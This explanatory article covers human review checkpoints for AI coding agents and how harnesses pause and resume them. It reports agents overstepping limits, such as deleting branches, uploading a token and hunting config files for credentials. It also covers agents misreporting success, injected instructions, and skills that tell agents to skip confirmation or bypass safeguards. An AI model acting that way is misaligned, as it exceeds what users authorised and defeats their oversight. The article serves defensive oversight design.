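# Milestone-triggered human review checkpoints for AI agents in development work

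## What is a milestone checkpoint, and what is it meant to catch?

A milestone checkpoint is a planned stop in an AI agent's work. When the agent reaches a recognisable event, such as a finished plan or a release about to go out, it waits until a person has examined the work and let it continue. Agents now write, test and ship software for hours without anyone watching, and AI companies use them for parts of the research behind new models. A misunderstanding in the first hour can affect everything an agent does for the rest of the day. The checkpoint gives someone a chance to find the misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct.

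An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a code repository (where a team keeps its code and the history of every change). The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls in that text and can block, pause or log them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes a loop in which the model receives a description of the current state, chooses an action, gets the result back and revises its plan. The harness ends the loop when the loop reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A pause belongs in the harness too, because there it takes effect even if the model would not have stopped on its own.

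Software reaches users through a development pipeline. Someone plans a change, writes the code and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. The author then opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for review. Once a reviewer approves the changes, they are merged into the main code and then released to production, the live system that customers use.

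Take an invented case. An engineer asks an agent to move a notification service, the program that sends a company's customers their e-mails and phone alerts, from an old database to a new one. The agent works on this for a day and passes five milestones:

1. Plan: a written account of what it will move, in what order, and what it will leave alone.
2. Schema: the layout of tables and fields in the new database.
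3. Passing tests: the service runs against the new database with made-up records.
4. Pull request: the changed code is ready for review.
5. Production migration: customers' real records are about to move.

A milestone is only an event. It becomes a checkpoint when somebody arranges for the work to go before a reviewer at that point. The engineer might put a blocking checkpoint before the production migration, so that the agent cannot go further until someone releases it. For the passing tests she might choose a non-blocking checkpoint: she gets a message with the results, and the agent carries on towards the pull request. If she opens the message two hours later and notices that the tests never cover customers who have opted out of alerts, the agent has spent two hours building on a gap. Some of that time turns into rework, work that must be redone because an earlier error was found late.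 (Programmers also say "checkpoint" for a stored copy of a program or model. "Saved state" is the clearer name for that.)

### Four ways of bringing a person in

Pausing at milestones is one of four competing arrangements, which differ mostly in what triggers the pause and how much the reviewer sees.

| Arrangement | What brings the person in | What the person judges | In the database move |
|---|---|---|---|
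| Permission prompt | Each action, apart from a list of harmless ones | One command or edit | Perhaps several hundred prompts in the day |
| Milestone checkpoint | An event chosen beforehand | A plan, a result or an imminent step | At most five pauses |
| Escalation on a signal | A sign of risk or doubt | Whatever set off the signal | None on a quiet day, many on a bad one |
| Review at the end | Completion of the task | Everything at once | One review, after the records have moved |

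By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands in a day's coding are harmless and should be approved, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The bigger problem is that each prompt shows only one small step. A command that creates a database table looks fine by itself, and someone would have to look at the whole schema to notice that the new tables have no field for opted-out customers.

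Escalation means passing a decision from an automated check to a person. Typical triggers, according to Zhou and colleagues, are an action that touches sensitive data, an irreversible operation, and confidence below some threshold. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user, and the harness prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Escalation takes almost none of the person's time while the work goes well, but it happens only when something triggers it, and an agent that is confidently wrong may not.

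Leaving all review until the end suits work that people can undo, such as a branch of bad code that the engineer can throw away. It doesn't suit work that sends alerts to customers' phones, because she can't recall ten thousand duplicates after they go out.

Milestones fall between these arrangements. The reviewer sees a complete piece of work, early enough to change it, and only a few times. But nobody reviews the work between milestones, and a lot can happen between an approved plan and a finished schema. Most sensible set-ups will therefore combine the arrangements, using milestones to check the direction of the work and a signal or a prompt for the few commands where a single one could do damage. Zhou and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a harness setting that operators can adjust by task and by tool.

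### What a review could reveal

At a checkpoint, a person reviews whether the work is still aligned, meaning that it matches what they intended and authorised. In AI research, "alignment" often refers to a model's goals, but here it describes a piece of work. Work can meet one of these two conditions and fail the other. The engineer surely intends that opted-out customers stay opted out, though she never wrote it down, and an agent can lose their preferences without exceeding any permission. It can also deliver the result she wanted by means she never allowed. Anthropic's auto mode is strict about authorisation. Its classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action, and a connection with the user's goal is not enough, so "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion.

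Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and reviews of plans and results are not equally good at exposing them.

The first problem on the list is overeagerness, and Anthropic has recorded real cases of it. Its agents have deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went past what the user would have approved. A review of the plan catches overreach that the agent announces, such as a last step that reads "delete the old database", but misses anything the agent improvises later. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. That search would not have appeared in any plan,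 and probably not in the finished code either, so a reviewer would need the log of the agent's actions to find it.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far the consequences of its work reach, for example by believing a shared database is a test copy. If the plan names the database, a reviewer who knows the system can spot the error at once. A reviewer who shares the agent's false belief will approve the plan, and passing tests won't reveal the error, because they check the notification service and not the neighbouring team's data.

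Injected instructions are commands that an attacker plants in a file, web page or tool output, where the agent reads them and may obey. Plan review is weak against them because the agent reads much of its material after the plan is approved. A pull request could expose the tampering if it left something in the code, such as an unfamiliar outside address, but it would not show that the agent had run a command that sent a password to an outsider.

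The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal. Because the model writes the plan and produces the result, it could make both look right, and a reviewer can find only the traces of that goal in the work. Anthropic reported in its description of auto mode that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates each model for it before release.

A reviewer who notices something wrong may not be able to tell what caused it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to download one invoice from a customer portal, where a malicious banner tells it to export the whole session history. If the agent exports too much, it may have obeyed the banner, or it may have ignored the banner and read its task too broadly. Better records of where each instruction came from would help, but the paper lists this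 among the open problems. The ambiguity matters less for the decision at the checkpoint, because Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action. It matters more afterwards, because a clearer instruction can fix a misunderstanding, while an injected command casts doubt on everything the agent has done since reading it.

### Where the idea comes from

Builders and engineers have long used hold points. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, from an Australian builder's quality manual, defines a hold point as one beyond which work may not proceed without a designated person's authorisation. At a witness point, the inspector may come and look, but the work can continue. These correspond to blocking and non-blocking checkpoints. Hold points are often placed just before work is covered up. MoDOT's *Hold Points*, a list from Missouri's transport department, requires an inspection of certain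 drainage pipes after the stone base of a road is complete and before the pavement covers them. Submitting a plan can also be a hold point, as it is for the testing plan in *PC RW50 Inspection Testing and Commissioning*, a rail specification from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires that the inspectors not be the people who did the work, a standard that an agent's own report that its tests pass would not meet. Product managers use a similar checkpoint called a stage gate, a decision between two phases of a project on whether the next one should go ahead.

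The other line of descent runs through software that guesses what its user wants. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when a program should act, when it should ask and when it should keep quiet. His test system, LookOut, read e-mail and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. Each course has one value if the user does want it and another if not, so the expected value of acting is

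p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

and the same form serves for asking and for doing nothing. The program takes whichever course scores highest. A question is usually better than a wrong action and worse than a right one, so asking wins in a middle band of probabilities.

Invented values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1 show how the range in which asking is best can shift, where p is the probability that the user wants the service. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.3 if the user wants the service and 0.8 if not, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6, and acting is worth 1 and 0.4. The program should then do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between there and 0.5, and act when p is above 0.5. If an unwanted action is worth 0 instead of 0.4, asking remains the best choice until p reaches 0.75. Horvitz also counted needless interruption as a drawback,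 and found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer of help.

At worst, LookOut could clutter a calendar, but by 2023 the concern was agents with authority over money and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that users approve decisions too important to delegate, such as a large and irreversible payment. It also suggested that agents "time out" at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them, which is a checkpoint set by the clock instead of by an event. Actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Shavit and colleagues also raised the problem of rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal. They noted that people who must approve many decisions have to make each one quickly, and asked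 whether minimum review times might help.

### Industry practice in 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes what companies do now (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A companion report on agents starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that they decide at points fixed in advance, with closer control over actions that are riskier, harder to undo or more sensitive. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. In the database move, the production migration would count at least as a high-stakes decision. A sudden search for credentials would count as outlier behaviour, which cannot be scheduled, so its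 review has to be triggered by a signal rather than a milestone.

In the products that Bengio and colleagues survey, the agent pauses, a person receives structured information, and work resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can request a simple confirmation or hand control back so that a person can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a tool call.

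Most of these gates, though, apply to single actions, and Bengio and colleagues find that per-action oversight is "already showing strain". Their evidence comes largely from the companies. In responses to a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic described approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the weakness by wearing reviewers down or by feeding them harmless-looking summaries that take advantage of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking.

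Companies that sell agents also benefit from fewer interruptions, and a warning about fatigue does not measure the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops. In Anthropic's data on real use, experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which looks more like a different way of supervising than like inattention.

Bengio and colleagues see graduated autonomy taking shape as the response. Approval requirements loosen as an agent builds a record of reliable work, while people review plans before execution, edit proposed actions and redirect the agent mid-task. They acknowledge that the controls in the companion report address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not an agent that works exactly as built and pursues a misaligned goal.

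## How does a milestone stop an agent and let it resume?

In the database move, after the agent has finished the code and the engineer has merged its pull request, the model sends the harness a tool call to run the production migration, say `migrate --target production`. A blocking checkpoint has to intercept that command before it runs, hold it for as long as the engineer needs, and then either run it or send the work back with her comments.

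### The pause, step by step

Detecting the event mostly means matching patterns. In Claude Code the usual tool is a hook, which Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines as a command or other handler that runs automatically at a set point in a session, such as before each tool call. The engineer could attach a hook to shell commands that start with `migrate`, but it would miss a migration that the agent wrapped in a script with another name. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code runs commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only the Bash tool never fires.

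When the pattern does match, the harness passes the command to the hook and waits for one of four decisions. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" refuses it, "ask" prompts the user, and "defer" ends the agent's turn with the call still pending. If hooks return different decisions, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, then allow. If a hook returns nothing, the call still has to pass the normal permission rules.

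When an engineer is at her desk, "ask" is enough. Deferral suits an agent that works in the background while she is in a meeting, but Claude Code supports it only in non-interactive sessions, which are started by another program, and only when the agent makes a single tool call in that turn. If the agent requests the migration and a log check together, the harness ignores the deferral with a warning and applies the normal rules. The migration command therefore needs its own permission rule in case the hook's deferral is ignored.

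The harness then has to save enough of the session to continue later. Claude Code keeps the transcript on disk with the pending call in it. LangGraph is LangChain's library for building agents as a graph of separate steps, or nodes. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a function call inside a node suspends the run, stores the state and waits indefinitely. The developer has to choose storage that survives a restart and resume with the same thread ID, since a new ID starts an empty run. Neither product stops outside data from changing during the pause. Customers go on changing their alert settings while the migration waits, so the record count an engineer reads at noon may be wrong by four o'clock.

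The system also has to collect the material for review. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that does this, the PermissionBridge, in an open-source framework for personal agents. It pauses the agent at the tool call and stores the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call. In the database move, that would give the engineer the command, its target and the agent's explanation. She would surely want the test results as well, preferably from the build server instead of the agent's summary.

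A reviewer needs to know that a request is waiting before she can review it. Claude Code can run a hook when it needs attention, and Anthropic gives an example that raises a desktop alert, but this only helps if someone is at the desk. The PermissionBridge sends the request to the user's Telegram chat, with buttons to approve or deny it, and also shows it on a web page. An answer in either place lets the waiting agent resume. Because one bridge serves every running agent, it gives each request a unique identifier and uses it to route the answer back. Without identifiers, an approval meant for the test database might be applied to the production database. For a step like this, the request should also go to a named person, because members of a team may each assume that someone else has looked at it.

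The reviewer's decision should leave a record of who approved which command, for which version of the code, and when. LangGraph lets the developer define the form of the answer, such as a yes or no with an optional note, and can reject an answer that doesn't fit. In Claude Code, the hook's reason for a refusal goes to the agent, but its reason for an approval goes only to a debug log. A team that wants a lasting record of approvals has to write one itself.

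If she approves, the program that started Claude Code resumes the session. The same tool call triggers the hook again, the hook returns "allow", and the migration runs. If she hasn't decided, the hook can defer again. If she refuses, the hook denies the call and passes on her reason, perhaps that the new tables still lack a field for opted-out customers, and the agent can go back and add it. With the PermissionBridge, she could also change the request herself before releasing it. When a non-interactive Claude Code session resumes, it doesn't restore its old permission mode unless that was plan mode. It starts in whatever mode a new run would have, which may require more or fewer approvals than before.

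### Enforced and merely instructed checkpoints

These mechanisms all run outside the model. A simpler method is to write "stop and ask before the production migration" in the agent's instructions. The agent will usually stop, just as it would with an external mechanism, but it may continue if the model overlooks the instruction or reads another that contradicts it.

In Thoughtworks' *How to implement effective review gates for AI-assisted development*, a developer describes building a small software library with GitHub Copilot, running Claude Opus 4.6. The developer told the agent to stop for review after each test and at each milestone, but these instructions were in a text file and nothing enforced them. The developer liked the small reviews but found that the agent didn't reliably follow the file. This is one person's experience on one project, without counts, but the account offers a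 general explanation, which is that models follow instructions with some probability, never with certainty. Instructions alone may therefore be enough for a documentation update, but not for a step that moves every customer's records.

The engineer has at least four ways to set up the checkpoint, and each has its own weak spot. (A protected branch is a line of code that GitHub lets nobody merge into until certain conditions hold.)

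| Checkpoint | Effect in the database move | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A line tells the agent to ask before migrating | The model overlooks it or follows a conflicting line |
| Hook | The harness holds the migration command | A command outside the pattern, or a run that never loads the hook |
| Protected branch | GitHub refuses to merge the migration code without an approval | Running the script without merging it |
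| Missing credential | The database refuses the agent's connection | A copy of the password that the agent can find |

For the migration, the credential is probably the strongest of these, because it works even if nobody foresaw the exact command. The engineer can keep the production password in a deployment system that uses it only after she approves. But a forgotten copy in a configuration file would give the agent a way around her approval, and in one case Anthropic recorded, an agent that met a login error searched through such files.

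Anthropic's *Permission modes* draws a related distinction between the mode, which determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox and other isolation, which determine what the action can reach once it runs. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses ordinary prompts. Administrators can also install organisation-wide hooks that users can't switch off in their own settings.

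Zhu and colleagues argue for structural constraints over conventions for the same reasons. By default, SemaClaw requires consent for every call to a tool that reaches outside the agent's own environment, while internal tools such as memory search run without it. The PermissionBridge is therefore a system of permission prompts by default, though a milestone could use the same pause.

### Skills that tell agents not to ask

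Somebody else's instruction can also cancel an instructed checkpoint. Developers now share skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to ask before running migrations, but the agent loads a popular database skill that includes an instruction to run them without confirmation. Only the model's judgement determines which instruction the agent follows.

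In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (October 2026), Sanko and Tian measured how common such lines are. They collected 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories, and had 1.53 million left after removing exact duplicates, files in other languages and files that weren't really skills. They split these into sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code, then used 36 search patterns, such as "without asking", to find 1.37 million candidate passages. Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 of them by hand. As a check, a language model independently labelled 1,000, and the two agreed well on the final test set (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier trained on these labels labelled the rest.

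In the hand-labelled sample, 36.4% of the candidate passages tightened oversight, 13.3% loosened it, and the rest gave no instruction about it. So authors who write about oversight usually ask for more of it. The classifier found at least one tightening instruction in 16.9% of skills and at least one loosening instruction in 5.8% (about 88,000 skills).

Of the loosening instructions, 33.9% told the agent to use an option that suppresses prompts or forces a command through, 27.4% told it to skip confirmation, and 16.0% told it not to stop. Another 7.1% told it to bypass a safeguard, for instance by committing code with the option that skips the usual checks. Seven in ten loosening instructions applied unconditionally, though a few words could have limited them to automated test runs. Tightening instructions most often required confirmation (46.3%).

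Most of these loosening instructions are conveniences, such as an option that answers yes for an author who is tired of confirming package installations. But they are more common in skills that can do damage. Among skills with equal amounts of language about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction, and they didn't have extra tightening instructions to compensate. But destructive commands showed no such association, and skills that write to a code repository had twice the odds of containing a tightening instruction. About 12,500 skills combined a loosening instruction with destructive commands, administrator rights or a download fed straight into the shell.

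This concentration makes repair easier. Just 960 of 86,048 distinct loosening passages accounted for half of all occurrences, and about 93% of edited copies left the oversight wording unchanged, so a small number of original authors could fix much of the problem. Security scanners can't yet detect these instructions reliably. The better of two open-source scanners caught 46% of them, and nearly a quarter of its warnings flagged instructions that tightened oversight. When Sanko and Tian asked the language model behind the scanners about oversight instead of malice, it caught 61%.

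The totals are rough and probably low. The search patterns retrieved an estimated 32% of loosening instructions (margin of error 14% to 75%), and the classifier missed about four in ten of those in a test set. The study also measured only which instructions skills contain, not whether agents follow them. If a skill includes an instruction to skip the migration prompt, a hook will still hold the command. A skill can do more harm where an enforced check has an override, because it can include an instruction to use the override.

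### Who says the milestone is reached?

The harness could pause whenever the agent writes a line such as "All tests pass", which is the most convenient trigger but an unreliable one. A misunderstanding that spoils the work can also lead the agent to report success, as when it wrongly believes its made-up records resemble the real ones. An agent that cuts corners can claim success too early, and if an agent never makes the claim, the review isn't triggered. The developer in Thoughtworks' account saw a milder problem, in which the agent sometimes marked a milestone as done and moved on without updating the related documents.

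An event that another program can observe is a safer trigger. The build server can run the tests and report the result, and GitHub registers a new pull request whatever the agent says. The migration command is a good trigger for the same reason, provided the agent has no other route to the database. Claude Code also has an event that fires when the agent marks a task complete, and a hook there could run the test suite before anyone relies on that status.

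Finished plans are a mixed case. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent decides when the plan is ready and calls a tool to present it. The harness then asks the user to approve the plan before the agent leaves plan mode. Presenting a plan too early does little harm, because the reviewer reads the plan itself and can see that it is unfinished. When the milestone is passing tests, the reviewer may see only a pass result, which is no more reliable than the tests.

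### Where pauses fail, and the usual remedies

The most familiar failure is code that changes after approval. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that buggy code can reach the main branch this way without review, and that an attacker can add something dangerous just before the merge. A setting that cancels approvals when new commits arrive prevents this. GitHub's *About protected branches* recommends it to teams worried that someone will slip unapproved content into an approved pull request. A second setting requires approval from someone other than whoever made the latest changes. Approvals can also lapse when updates to the main code that the pull request is based on bring in new changes.

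Commands have the same problem because a Claude Code hook can rewrite a command before it runs. In auto mode, the harness may refuse the rewritten command because the automated review covered the original. The agent can submit the rewritten command for review, and the harness then discards any further rewrites so that the reviewed command is the one that runs.

An approval can also cover more than the reviewer saw. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced a change that stopped the site from combining approvals from separate pull requests. Before that, code could enter a protected branch without an approved pull request of its own. In Claude Code, some permission dialogs have an option that both approves the action and switches to auto mode. An engineer who accepts it for a harmless test also changes how the harness handles later commands. Administrators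 can hide the options that save new permission rules, and each approval should name one command and one version of the code. In LangGraph, if one node contains several questions, the library matches answers to questions by position. If the code skips a question on the second pass, the answer about the schema could be attached to the question about production. LangChain tells developers to keep the order fixed.

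When no reviewer is available, the work should wait, and silence should never count as approval. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Claude Code sets no time limit on a deferred call, but it deletes the saved session after 30 days by default. SemaClaw sessions can time out, but any user activity extends them, including a response to the approval request. If a hook callback before a tool call exceeds its time limit in Anthropic's developer kit, the harness blocks the call. For the migration, the engineer should name a deputy before she goes on holiday. Whoever releases the migration after a long wait should repeat the tests, because the records will have changed.

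During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask for approval. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies every request that would otherwise prompt for approval, which is the safe default for a nightly job. According to Anthropic, when an organisation requires approval for certain connected tools, approval requests for those tools still go to the controlling program, even in the mode that bypasses prompts.

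A checkpoint that never loads is a more serious problem. Anthropic recommends "bare" mode for scripts that should behave identically on every machine, but this mode skips the automatic search for hooks, so a migration hook that relies on that search won't load. The team has to pass the hook's settings explicitly or keep the barrier outside the agent, as with the database password. Plan reviews can also be skipped, because a non-interactive run offers the tool for presenting a plan only if something can receive the prompt.

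Agents also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which report back when they finish. A checkpoint that covered only the main conversation would miss a migration that a sub-agent ran. In Claude Code, hooks from settings files, administrators and plugins also fire inside sub-agents, and the hook receives an identifier for the sub-agent that made the call. If a background sub-agent in a non-interactive run needs permission and no hook returns a decision, the harness denies the call. A hook can also act as a checkpoint on the sub-agent's report. In auto mode, sub-agents can deliver reports through a special tool, and a hook can block the delivery. The harness then prompts the sub-agent to retry, up to three times. If the hook keeps blocking delivery, the waiting conversation gets only a note that no report came through.

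Resuming an agent can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph restarts the whole node rather than continuing from the line where it paused, so everything before the pause happens again. If the node e-mails customers a maintenance notice and then waits for approval, they get a second notice when the engineer approves. When one graph runs inside another, the enclosing node restarts too. The manual for CloudWeGo's Eino, another agent framework, describes the same behaviour and adds that the node's original input is lost unless the developer saved it.

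LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node. Developers in a forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, complained that splitting nodes felt like needless extra structure, but it does work. The alternative is to make the action idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. For example, setting a record's status to "pending" twice is harmless, but adding a new record twice leaves a duplicate. Claude Code doesn't run the deferred call until the hook allows it, but the hook fires again on resumption, so a hook that messages the engineer should first check whether it has already done so.

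In LangGraph, ordinary error handling can also prevent the pause. The library pauses a run by raising an exception, the signal that programs use for errors. If a developer has wrapped the step in code that catches every exception, that code catches this one too, and the agent continues to the migration without asking anyone.

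## Which events deserve a pause?

A harness can stop an agent at almost any event it can detect, so a team has to decide which events are worth a person's time. If the engineer stopped the database move at all five milestones, she would do five reviews in a day and learn little from some of them.

The first consideration is how much later work depends on the decision. If the agent chooses a table layout in the morning, every query it writes that day assumes that layout, so a mistake takes more work to fix as the day goes on. A badly named test file affects nothing else, and the reviewer can fix it at any time.

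She should also ask whether anyone could undo the result. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for building rules into an agent's reasoning, requires human confirmation for irreversible actions even when they appear to comply with every rule. The case for asking first is weaker when undoing is easy. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result, and acting can be the better choice if corrections are easy. But a partial recovery shouldn't count as undoing. The engineer could restore a database from last night's backup, but she would lose every change customers had made since.

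Whether an event deserves a pause also depends on how it affects people outside the project, such as customers or a neighbouring team that reads the same database. The size of an action is a poor guide to that effect. Chen and colleagues point out that one checkbox or command argument can have disproportionate consequences. For example, `migrate --target test` and `migrate --target production` differ by a single word.

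The last two considerations are how uncertain the agent is and whether there is enough for a reviewer to judge yet. A person's answer is most useful where the agent would otherwise guess. A reviewer who receives a one-line plan can approve only the intention.

### Too early and too late

Waiting gives a reviewer more to look at, but it also lets the agent build more on a decision that may be wrong. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) argue that teams should adjust the timing of an agent's steps so that people can still influence what it does. In their example, an agent picks an architectural dependency and then writes the components and tests around it. A developer who reviews the finished work may see at once that the choice was wrong, but changing it may take substantial rework. At the start, she might have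 known too little to choose. A pause is useful when she knows enough to decide and can still act on the decision.

Reichel and colleagues distinguish speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is distributed over time). A team can hold an agent back at a few decisions and let it run freely elsewhere. They also argue that a review at one stage can't always replace a review at another. The engineer could check every line of the pull request and still miss that nobody had mentioned opted-out customers.

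Reichel and colleagues base their vision paper on a review of 20 sources (8 academic, 12 from outside academic publishing) about why people deliberately slow down software development. Most of those sources assume that developers write the code themselves and so have time to reflect as they write. That assumption no longer holds when agents write the code. The paper doesn't test checkpoints, but Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions and review afterwards.

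Some evidence suggests that questions can come too early. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted gaps in programming and database tasks, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they often appear in the description itself. This was one model on one kind of task, but the overall drop is large.

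*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined real commissions on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Where clients disclosed requirements missing from their first request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that an early round of questions settles many of the missing requirements but leaves a substantial share open. The timestamps don't show when the freelancers began to code, so the figure can't identify the best moment for a plan review.

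For the database move, I would have the agent read the old database and the code that uses it, then present its plan, and change nothing until the engineer has reviewed the plan.

### The five milestones

| Milestone | What depends on it | Undoing it | Others affected | Enough to judge? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | All the work that follows | Free until work starts | Nobody yet | Yes, if the agent has explored first | Block |
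| Schema | All code for the new database | Hours of rework | Any team that reads the tables | Yes | Notify |
| Passing tests | The pull request | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Little beyond a pass result | Neither |
| Pull request | Colleagues' later changes | Harder once others build on it | Everyone who uses the main code | Yes | Block the merge |
| Production migration | The live service | Partly impossible | Every customer | Yes, after a rehearsal on a copy | Block |

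The agent's uncertainty has no column because it varies from run to run.

The agent waits for an engineer to review its plan because ten minutes of reading can save a day of work. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, would put the human checkpoint on irreversible steps rather than routine ones, and cites research in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. That finding is a good reason not to treat an approved plan as permission for the migration, but a weaker reason to skip the plan review, which is mainly meant to prevent rework and is worth the time if the engineer catches one wrong assumption.

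The schema is the hardest case to decide. Blocking would be defensible because so much code depends on it, but if the plan already contains the proposed tables, the engineer has seen most of the schema and a message listing the differences from the plan is enough. If she reads the message within an hour, she risks about an hour of rework. She should block instead if the plan left the layout open or if another team's programs read the tables.

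She can drop the message about passing tests. The agent is responsible for fixing failures, and she will see that the tests passed when she gets the pull request. Gaps in the tests are easier to spot in the plan's list of tests or in the test code.

The pull request only needs to block the merge, so the agent can rehearse the migration on a copy of the data while the reviewer reads it. The agent must stop for her approval before the production migration, however confident it is and however many earlier steps she has approved. On a smaller job, such as correcting spelling in the alert templates, the pull request would be the only checkpoint needed.

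Published agent loops also tend to place human approval near dangerous steps. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue, the Loop Library. A loop is a reusable specification that gives an agent a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory, so that nobody has to prompt it step by step. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly where actions are destructive, touch production, involve money or reach outside parties. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to verify the result, while 70% rely on automatic tests or rules. The catalogue isn't a random sample, Macedo had to infer some entries from the text, and the counts don't measure whether the approvals stopped anything. The 64% without human approval aren't necessarily unsafe, since a loop that tidies documentation, for example, may do nothing irreversible.

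### A rule for unscheduled pauses

A schedule covers only the events that someone foresaw. For the rest, a common escalation rule joins three conditions:

pause if p̂ < τ, or the next action is irreversible, or c > B

Here p̂ is the agent's estimate of its probability of success, τ is a threshold, c is what the run has cost so far, and B is its budget.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from the cost of a review, r, and the cost of an error, e. As in Horvitz's calculation, the agent takes the course with the better expected result. If it has probability p of being right, it should ask whenever (1 − p) × e, the expected cost of acting, is greater than r, which gives

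τ = 1 − r/e

Suppose a review takes the engineer 15 minutes. If a wrong decision would cause an hour of rework, the agent should ask for a review whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 75%. If a wrong decision would cause five hours of rework, the threshold rises to 95%. These thresholds assume that the estimate is accurate and that the reviewer always gets the decision right.

A yes-or-no test for irreversibility can miss harm that accumulates in small steps. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, gives each action a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person reauthorises it. If the engineer scored each test alert to a real customer at 0.1 and set the limit at 1, the agent would pause after the tenth alert. Someone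 has to choose the scores, and one careless choice weakens the control for every action of that kind.

A budget can limit money, elapsed time or tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and IT systems, treats a budget as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. A budget catches an agent that is going in circles, even if nobody knows why, but it won't catch a fast mistake such as a wrong migration, which might take thirty seconds.

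The harness can track the budget by itself, and it can recognise irreversible actions if someone has listed them well. The estimate of success usually has to come from a model.

### Do agents know when they need help?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 coding tasks and had a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success. When the second agent reviewed finished work, its average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failing attempts were at least 70%, so the rule with τ at 0.7 would have let those attempts through.

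A team can easily correct a constant bias by rescaling the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT and reduced its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, to 0.01. But the estimates barely separated good attempts from bad ones, which is harder to fix. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the estimates for finished work scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Rescaling doesn't change their order, so no threshold would make them a good trigger.

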